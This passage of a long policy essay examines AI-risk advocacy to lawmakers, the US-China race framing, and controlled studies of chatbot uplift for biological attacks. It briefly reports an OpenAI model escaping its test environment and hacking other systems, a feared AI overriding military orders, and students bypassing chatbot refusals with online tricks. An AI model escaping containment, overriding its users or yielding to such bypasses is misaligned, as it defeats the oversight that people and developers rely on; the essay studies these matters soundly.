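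The argument is strong on testing, because an officer who sees the words "safety case" may reasonably assume that the system has met a military standard. But Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify a weapon that passed an easier test because of warnings about extinction. They also treat AI companies and safety organisations largely as one camp, although the CNAS report on misaligned military systems asked for more demanding tests before commanders trust such systems. They criticise warnings about extinction as well as warnings about China, but on Sears's account only the warnings about China are a reason to hurry, and the risk of extinction is a reason for states to hold back together.

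Sears wanted governments to act on dangers that have never occurred, which means relying on experts' judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West distrust claims that nobody can verify, especially when they come from people selling the product. Someone who thinks loss of control is a real possibility will find this standard of proof too high, because there are no accident statistics for loss of control and, if the worst fears are right, none could be collected in time.

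### Did the advocates cause the race?

The critics describe a plausible mechanism, but the United States and China were rivals long before anyone testified about frontier AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired, referred to China 696 times in the report that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined. They assigned about 11 percent of their labels in that report to military themes and 3 percent to regulation. In President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the shares were about 2 percent and 20 percent. After a year of warnings about bioweapons, the order was mainly about managing risk. The comparison measures vocabulary, and a commission on national security will naturally write about rivals, but nothing in it suggests that the warnings of 2023 had pushed the White House towards a race.

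Amodei's written testimony of July 2023 mentions adversaries before it mentions any weapon. Explaining why he was developing a technology he thought so dangerous, he said that its benefits could be profound and that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI. He also said that if the United States gave the technology up, it would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He never named China in the testimony. He cited these adversaries as a reason to continue, and later cited America's lead as a reason it could adopt strict standards and perhaps slow down.

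A listener could easily remember the rival and forget the slowdown, as Senator Hawley did in his questions about China. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows that Hawley had listed national security among his four priorities, with workers, children and consumers, before Amodei spoke. In June, Cain (2023), a journalist and think-tank fellow who had come to talk about human rights, had described China's surveillance state to another Judiciary subcommittee in *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism*. Amodei lent a scientist's authority to a view that senators could have got from many other people, and the hearing would probably have gone much the same without his remark about adversaries.

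**Chip export controls.** The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the testimony of 2023, so the hearings could not have caused the restrictions. People concerned about AI safety may still have had some influence, because Matheny had earlier founded a research centre at Georgetown University whose analysts had argued for such controls. But their case matched what defence officials already wanted, and the fear that China would use American chips for weapons was enough to justify the policy.

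Safety-minded companies then became some of the policy's firmest supporters. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei said that he still worried about a race. He argued that if the two countries were nearly level, both would have every economic and military reason to continue unless they had very strong evidence of danger. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy also suits its business.

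The government did not follow this advice for long. That same month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved customers in China. Safety advocates would presumably have prevented this if they had been driving the policy. Export controls are also an imperfect example of speed replacing safety, because they slow China down. The problem is that Washington had accepted the case for a lead without the strict standards that, in Amodei's plan, the lead was meant to make possible.

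In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The case for the advocates' influence is strongest here. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted that officials would soon ask whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project", and the idea of racing towards human-level AI had come from people in and around the AI laboratories rather than from the armed forces.

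Even so, Congress had created the commission in 2000 to watch China, and it would probably have recommended some large AI programme in any case. It took the programme's goal from the AI world. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project partly to control the technology and to be able to slow down at critical moments. The commission's subject was competition with China, so it had little reason to give those purposes as much weight as he did.

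In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and urged Congress to cut off the supply, according to Mishra (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes*. He described America's advantage in chips as decisive but fleeting, and wanted to use it to deal with AI's dangers properly. But a politician who agreed that the advantage was fleeting could cite that as a reason for American companies not to pause.

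The Defense Department, whose AI strategy that month put speed ahead of alignment, would have wanted to move quickly even without Anthropic. Politicians such as Ted Cruz were already describing regulation as a gift to China. The advocates bear some responsibility, though for less than the critics suggest. They had said for three years that safety depended on American leadership, which made it hard for them to argue that the country could safely give some of it up.

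### Who else could act in time

Aschenbrenner replies that his critics have no better institution to offer. In *IV. The Project*, another part of *Situational Awareness*, he said he was mainly describing what would happen. Whether people liked it or not, he argued, the government would take charge of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a merger of the leading laboratories rather than outright nationalisation. He compared the moment to March 2020, when American officials who had dismissed Covid-19 shut down the country within weeks.

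He also thought the government should take charge, because a private company could not protect its models from the full force of Chinese espionage. He did not think a chief executive should command what would amount to the world's most powerful weapon, since democracies had long ago decided that elected governments should control their armies. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year when the situation changed every week, and that managing it would be "more like fighting a war". Like Khlaaf and Myers West, he objects to technologists deciding how much risk the public should bear, but he would give that decision to very different people than they would.

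Other defenders of the security approach make a more modest case. Some of the critic's readers answered that political opposition to AI safety had become so strong that defence officials might be the only people able to persuade Republicans. They wanted conversations with those officials, not necessarily a Manhattan Project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that it is usually easier to get one state to act than to start a multilateral effort, so national measures can be a first step towards international ones.

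The modest case is persuasive for things that security agencies already do well, such as protecting secrets and tracking foreign programmes. Aschenbrenner's own historical example weakens his larger claim. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, yet the government at first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research and did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941. Leo Szilard, who had drafted the letter, thought official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year. The government then built the bomb quickly, but when Szilard and other scientists asked it to hold back, they no longer controlled the decision.

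## Which message did lawmakers respond to?

People who led with misuse expected lawmakers to dismiss a warning about machines escaping human control. Akash Wasil and the staff of ControlAI gave lawmakers versions of that warning in meetings and published accounts of what happened. They were campaigning rather than running experiments, and they had reason to hope for a good reception. Still, theirs seem to be the fullest accounts of how lawmakers react when a stranger brings up extinction, and nobody seems to have published a comparable record of meetings about bioweapons or hacking.

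Lawmakers can listen politely to a warning without believing it, and can believe it for years without passing a law, so it matters whether an advocate counts listening, belief or legislation as a response.

### Wasil's meetings with congressional staff

Before he went to Washington in May 2023, Wasil asked 10 to 20 people working on AI governance for advice. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent person told him not to go. He then emailed staffers who handled technology policy. According to Akash and hath, his 50 to 70 meetings were mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

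He was prepared for staffers to say that extinction sounded like science fiction, but few had firm views on AI risk. Many could easily imagine AI threatening global security, and some told him they already worried about something like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the "Terminator" films. LeCun thought those films had misled the public, but they seem to have made the danger easier for these staffers to discuss.

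The loss-of-control message explains only part of this reception. Wasil's email mentioned his employer, the Center for AI Safety, and a response he was writing to a government consultation on AI accountability. In the meetings he introduced his subject as global security risks from advanced AI, and he also cited the one-sentence statement on extinction once it came out. He presented loss of control as only one threat among several, which he later regretted. Staffers agreed to see him largely because AI was suddenly important and they knew little about it. He doubted that emails about any other issue would have got him so many meetings. An advocate who talked only about bioweapons could probably have got into the same offices that spring.

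Once he was there, staffers often asked about extinction, though others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate without losing to China. About one office in ten told him that its member was keen to introduce or help lead AI legislation, and staffers introduced him to two members of Congress. But he noticed that many people who seemed sincerely worried about extinction had no intention of working on it and were just glad that somebody else was. He counted about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about the risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thought that finding such allies was probably the most useful result of the trip.

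Four allies from some sixty meetings is a hard result to judge, because nobody knows how many a campaigner for DNA screening would have found. Wasil warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time. He gave more weight to what they did afterwards, and only a minority took steps such as sending him questions or introducing him to colleagues.

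### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI gave extinction much more prominence in its briefings. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. A little over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. According to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), at least four in five knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot. One in three agreed to back a public statement citing the risk of extinction.

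She began by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and handing over the list of signatories. If she had made the claim herself, the natural reply would have been "How so?", and she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. Some parliamentarians were struck to find Bill Gates on the list. She then explained how companies train AI systems and why they cannot fully predict how the systems will behave. She thought talk of AI escaping containment could seem abrupt without this groundwork.

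The doubts she met were often about AI in general. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Someone who believes that will not fear that ChatGPT could help make a virus, so an advocate who led with bioweapons would have met the same objection. A parliamentarian assured her that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it.

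Signatures are hard to interpret because the statement combines the two messages. It recalls the experts' warning of extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It does not mention misalignment or loss of control. A signatory might be worried about an AI that escapes human control, a hostile state with a superintelligence, or the government breaking another promise. ControlAI has since put more emphasis on security. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes the signatories as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. Fortune's July 2026 article on the campaign, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), said that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be.

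Later totals come from two sources close to the campaign. The British and American figures are from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), an assessment by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. The Canadian figures are from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), written by the researcher who leads ControlAI's work in Canada.

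| Country and period | Briefed | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, to mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | One in three |
| Britain, to 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 signatories |
| United States, about nine months to May 2026 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | None reported |
| Canada, July 2025 to November 2026 | More than 135 lawmakers | More than 40, for a separate Canadian statement |

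lgonza puts the British success rate at 48.5 percent. That rate leaves out politicians who signed by email or before a meeting began, so dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings would exaggerate what a briefing achieves. The rise from a third to nearly a half may mean that the advisers got better at explaining the danger. But it also has a social explanation, which García Martínez gives herself. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After forty or fifty, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Constituents were writing to them as well. She also credits events outside the campaign, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes. Later signatories were therefore responding partly to one another and to the news.

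The people who accepted a briefing had also chosen to hear about AI, and the campaign reported its own results. Even if the first 70 had been a random sample, a result of one in three would be consistent with a true rate of about 22 to 44 percent.

lgonza tried to supply a comparison by setting ControlAI beside eight other British campaigns. The nearest match was Zero Hour, which took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill, or some 45 a year. ControlAI signed up its 125 at a rate of about 94 a year. But none of the eight campaigns concerned AI. They suggest that ControlAI recruited quickly, and they can't tell us whether bioweapons would have recruited faster.

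People did sign a statement about extinction, despite an early prediction that nobody would. Leading with extinction can work, so anyone who still prefers to lead with misuse has to argue that misuse works better.

### Polls and message tests

Researchers have compared messages more carefully on voters than on lawmakers. The closest comparison is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling, so on average they saw each message three or four times. Because people had to choose, they could not rate everything as important.

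Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups.

This seems to support leading with misuse, because messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction among conservatives, whom advocates of regulation have found hardest to reach. In the Social Change Lab's British trial, extinction also did far worse than environmental harms. But people who are unmoved by the risk of extinction might still be alarmed by a model that resists being switched off.

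The method also only ranks messages against one another, so a theme can come last and still worry most people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of the public said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that had held steady. Their study also asked what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, which is a different decision from the one a lawmaker faces in a meeting. Jobs ranked above both weapons and extinction, so advocates who chose messages by popularity would talk about neither.

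The researchers suggest three reasons why the message about extinction scored poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unconnected with their own lives. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers say nobody has tested them directly on AI. The first explanation looks incomplete, because the message about weapons of mass destruction also reminds people of death and scored better.

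A real event may matter more than the type of danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the second round, more was publicly known about an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second script used that story instead of the executives, and participants who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering began to find it plausible. Most had not heard of the incident,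 and many were horrified.

In Britain, by contrast, García Martínez relied on famous names, and they impressed parliamentarians. Perhaps politicians care more than voters about who else has signed, or perhaps conservative Americans distrust those three executives.

The focus groups cannot show which message is stronger. Engagious gives no sample size, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including a new admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. They put two risks, people using AI to cause catastrophes and AI acting by itself, under "future problems" and did not score them separately. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This complicates arguments about which message to use.

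Opinion polls are even less help. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* reports American voters' views on a medical AI that could also help create more powerful viruses. Sixty percent wanted developers to build it slowly and under regulation, 33 percent wanted nobody to build it, and 7 percent wanted companies to be free to build it. The figures were almost the same for an AI that could both defend computers and attack them. Misuse clearly worries voters, but the poll does not show that it worries them more than an AI nobody can control.

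*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters on how likely and how harmful they thought 18 scenarios were, including misuse and existential threats. Their ratings show what people find plausible before anyone has tried to persuade them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) has the same limit, since it draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023 that show officials' opinions but not which warning would change them.

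### What members raised in public

Nobody seems to have counted how often members of Congress bring up misuse and loss of control in hearings. Most questions at the July 2023 Senate hearing were about neither. In June 2025, loss of control came up repeatedly at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from "The Matrix" in which the last humans fight a rogue army of machines. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence.

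Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes other members at the same hearing. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a mistake by any country, including America, could release an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

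The hearing supports both sides of the argument over the national-security framing. A committee that Congress created to deal with China held one of the more serious discussions of loss of control, so the framing did not exclude the subject. But Krishnamoorthi also went from a machine nobody controls to a foreign government's ambitions in a couple of sentences, which is the shift that critics of the framing fear.

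Members often raise neither danger unprompted. Newsday reported on a 2026 House session at which one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about pornographic deepfakes. A third, John McGuire of Virginia, feared that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because of its own moral conclusions. A machine that overrides its users is close to loss of control, though a defence hawk and a safety researcher would want quite different remedies.

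In Britain, peers who raise loss of control have cited the security services. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate in January 2026 on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* quotes a speaker in the Lords who cited the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and then cited the government's AI Security Institute. Advocates can evidently use the language of national security to discuss loss of control as well as terrorism.

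Counting hearings by keyword would be unreliable, because a search for "control" would pick up export controls and a search for "China" would pick up trade. Researchers would have to read each question and record whether the member feared a criminal, a foreign state, a company or the AI system itself. They would also have to account for what witnesses said, since members tend to ask about what they have just heard.

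### From support to law

Britain is the best place to see whether support for ControlAI's message leads to legislation. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more than 70 MPs and peers had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back a ban on building superintelligence in the country. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Signing the letter was a bigger commitment than signing the earlier statement because the letter supported a particular bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced days before. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

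ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. In March he had proposed amending a government cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

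Backbenchers and peers can give a cause respectability, but ministers control most of the legislative timetable. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The count covers only disclosed meetings, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Still, a campaign can persuade half the parliamentarians it meets and barely reach the people who decide. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

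One campaign on lgonza's list, the Big Ask, did get the law it sought. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 to win a binding climate act. It collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, which is very easy for an MP to sign. But about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs, more than a hundred organisations joined in, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Voters already accepted that climate change was a problem, an advantage ControlAI lacked when it started.

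The misuse message did no better in Congress. The bill on weapons of mass destruction that grew out of the framework by Romney and his colleagues lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, so its failure doesn't prove much. The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reports that dozens of members began promoting new AI proposals in September 2026, after years of limited action. By then American legislators, too, had a bill to ban superintelligence before them, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

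### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have warned some lawmakers about misuse and others about loss of control, then compared what they did. Such a study would not be hard to run, and its first stage could use the method of the 2023 experiment in which researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Researchers could randomly divide the offices into three groups and send them the same invitation from the same sender, with an opening paragraph about a bioweapon, a model that evades its developer, or AI in general. If about one office in ten responded, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of two or three percentage points between groups.

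That would measure who gets a hearing. To measure belief, researchers could randomise the order of topics in each briefing. Every lawmaker would hear about both dangers, so an advocate who thinks both are real would not have to hide either. Detecting a difference as large as a third versus a half would take about 270 briefings. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, according to Andrea, so one small organisation could have run such a trial as part of its ordinary work.

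A better test than counting signatures would be for someone unconnected with the campaign to ask the lawmakers, some months later, which dangers they remembered and which policies they supported. The most informative policies to ask about would be those that mainly address one danger, such as customer screening for misuse and oversight of a company's internal models for loss of control. If lawmakers who heard about bioweapons first supported both, that would be the first direct evidence for the practice argument. If they supported only screening, the misuse message would have gained advocates a hearing without winning support for action on loss of control.

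Such a trial could no longer settle whether Amodei chose well in July 2023, because lawmakers have since seen AI systems misbehave outside the laboratory. Those who laughed at the idea then might now take it seriously.

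## How good was the evidence that AI helps attackers?

Advocates led with misuse partly because officials could check the danger, but in the summer of 2023 they had little evidence to check. Anthropic had shown its biology study only in private briefings, and nobody had published a controlled experiment testing whether a chatbot made an attacker more dangerous than a search engine did.

To measure uplift, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task and internet access, but give only one group a model. Judges then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' scores. Without a control group, which has the internet but no model, researchers can't tell whether a student who got alarming information from a chatbot would have found it on Google in ten minutes.

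Groups also differ by chance, so researchers calculate how often a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear if the model made no difference. They conventionally call a result statistically significant if that probability is below 5 percent. A result that is not significant does not show that the model was useless, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

### An hour with chatbots at MIT

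The exercise that Stuart Russell described to senators in July 2023 had no control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that three groups of three or four non-scientists in an MIT class had an hour to get chatbots to help them start a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause one, pointed to published research on making them and suggested ways round some safety checks. They sometimes refused to answer, but two groups got past the refusals with tricks they had found online. The third group, which pretended to be worried about laboratory leaks, met no refusals.

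Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", even to people with little laboratory training. Their evidence was much weaker than this claim. They described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments. They also admitted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert all the way to a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if released deliberately. The students could use search engines on their own devices, and nobody tried to follow any of the advice.

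That October, some of the same researchers published a second study, this time of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter: *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). They removed the safeguards from one such model and asked people with some training in biology to question it while making their bad intentions obvious. The participants collected several, but not all, of the necessary pieces of information. Like the first study, this one had no comparison group working without a model. The researchers proposed making developers legally liable for catastrophes that follow from releasing a model's weights.

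### The sceptics and the money

Defenders of open models valued being able to inspect and modify a model without a company's permission, and they feared that bioweapons would become the excuse for a ban. In late 2023 a pseudonymous writer made the case for open models in *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), which followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper had argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly.

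1a3orn argued that the danger should be taken seriously only if the model supplies information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and if lacking that information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. A person who knows how an atomic bomb works still cannot build one without enriched uranium, so governments control uranium and do not restrict physics textbooks. If the hard part of making a biological weapon is growing and handling the virus, a chatbot that explains the theory helps little.

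The cited works met neither condition. One was an overview whose author called the risks "still largely speculative". Others were statements by Anthropic, including Amodei's testimony, which rested on data outsiders could not see. 1a3orn granted that these statements were some evidence, but thought them a poor basis for law. The most frequently cited experiment was the MIT exercise.

1a3orn also questioned the funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with the effective altruism movement, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the MIT exercise's authors worked. It had also given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the exercise. 1a3orn suggested that the funder might have wanted to know the truth but mistakenly paid for experiments that could not reveal it, or that it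 might have wanted citations to support a policy it had already chosen.

Politico's Brendan Bordelon had also been reporting on this funding. In October 2023 he described how Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that the fellows' network drew lawmakers' attention from present harms to remote catastrophes, and that licensing rules would protect the largest companies. In December he reported that RAND, whose president had warned the Senate about bioweapons that March, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI.

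A senator who heard about bioweapons from a think tank, a visiting expert and a member of staff might reasonably have counted three independent opinions, when all three might have depended on one donor. A shared donor doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. Someone who had worked for a grantee for a year and a half replied to 1a3orn that the funder had never asked for particular research. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher wrote the paper 1a3orn liked best, on why knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a weapon.

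In other replies, several people, including a SecureBio employee, agreed that nobody had shown that existing models increased the risk. They said they were worried about future models, and that the policy paper had not asked for a ban on any model then available. A researcher who worked on the open-weights study accepted that it could not support a claim about current models because it had no group using only Google. But the same people thought it very likely that a model good enough to help cure cancer would also be good enough to help make a weapon.

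They also said that biosecurity researchers could not publish their best evidence, because a convincing demonstration might also serve as instructions for an attack. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants laws passed based on secret evidence has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding, and should pay its critics to examine the work. This demand is fair and applies equally to Anthropic's private briefings in Washington.

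The two sides also had very different death tolls in mind. 1a3orn thought that even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters could be acceptable if open models sped up cures for cancer. Others feared engineered pandemics. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimated that releasing the weights of models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The estimate assumed that a release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by the writer's count killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate depends heavily on the "somewhat more", and the writer called it quite uncertain. Still, it explains why people could worry so much about a pandemic that would probably not happen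 in any given year.

### The first controlled trials

In the summer of 2023, RAND ran a study with the control group that earlier evidence had lacked. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites Amodei's testimony and one of Bordelon's articles as examples of the disagreements it was meant to inform. Twelve teams of three researchers played terrorists or other attackers and planned a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored each plan from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (flawless).

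Plans from the teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from the teams without one scored 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, a gap of that size would still arise by chance well over half the time. No plan was good enough to carry out. One chatbot refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, while the other answered more freely but needed constant checking.

The sample was too small to exclude a modest effect. The published figures imply that the chatbots could have made plans anywhere from about a point worse to three-quarters of a point better. Results from the extra teams that RAND added to one scenario showed that much besides access to a chatbot mattered. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third from last, though they had a model. A team skilled at getting round a chatbot's safeguards scored highest of all, but Mouton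 and colleagues found that this was mainly because it read academic papers carefully. The team had also missed the final round of judging, in which every other team's score fell.

The study tested planning but not laboratory work, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be even harder. They also reported that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over fifty years used a biological weapon, and that the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero.

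RAND's result weakens the harsher of 1a3orn's two explanations. RAND's president had warned of AI-designed weapons, and RAND had a large grant from Open Philanthropy, yet it published a finding that the chatbots available at the time did not help.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, reported a larger trial. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy whose founder took a box of test tubes to the White House, set five written research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Graders marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

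Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI said that with 100 people it could have detected only very large effects. The company called the result at most a mild uplift. Testimony about AI had mostly concerned amateurs gaining the skills of experts, but in this study the biologists seemed to gain more than the students. This may be partly because OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that never refused, while the students used an ordinary one.

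By the end of 2024 the published evidence favoured the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by researchers from several universities and companies, found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk.

### Thresholds and a real laboratory

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent. Both companies called this a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice cause mass harm. Anthropic made a similar judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, placing it at the lower of two thresholds, which covers known types of weapon but not new ones.

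This kind of precaution is sensible for a company but gives outsiders only weak evidence of danger, because "we cannot rule it out" can mean that the danger is near or that the tests are poor. Outsiders were meanwhile arguing about what the tests missed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that safety assessments wrongly assumed that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by practice. They thought that without this assumption, the models available at the time were already dangerous.

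The research group Active Site tested the assumption in a laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to learn techniques that a virologist would need, using a harmless virus. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals and safety training but no instructions. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biological filters switched off.

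Four of the 77 people who had access to AI models completed the central sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 who did not (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded in either group, the result was compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues therefore looked at partial progress as well. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these gaps was significant among all participants. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models got through. Combining the results, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had planned.

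The group with a model and the group without one both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people with one became less convinced that it did.

The models looked far more useful on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which also appeared in February, found that non-experts with AI were about four times as accurate on such problems as those with only the internet. According to Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, the non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests, and the models' refusals did little to stop them.

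In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND found another cause for the difference between the two trials. Many readers had put the difference down to tacit knowledge, reasoning that a chatbot can tell people what to do but cannot give them manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial to re-examine a step that needed no manual skill, in which participants chose materials from a list and decided how to combine them. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method.

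Twelve people went on to succeed at this task, a success rate of 21 percent for the hands-on work if measured against 56 people, or 41 percent if measured against 29. The models had given much of the bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes. They could not know whether the people who chose wrongly would otherwise have succeeded, and SecureBio has warned about this danger since 2023. But the improvement in the models makes it unsafe to treat the trial as proof of a permanent barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals already rely too much on attackers' inexperience. They base this on their own years of lab work, so it is informed opinion and not a measurement.

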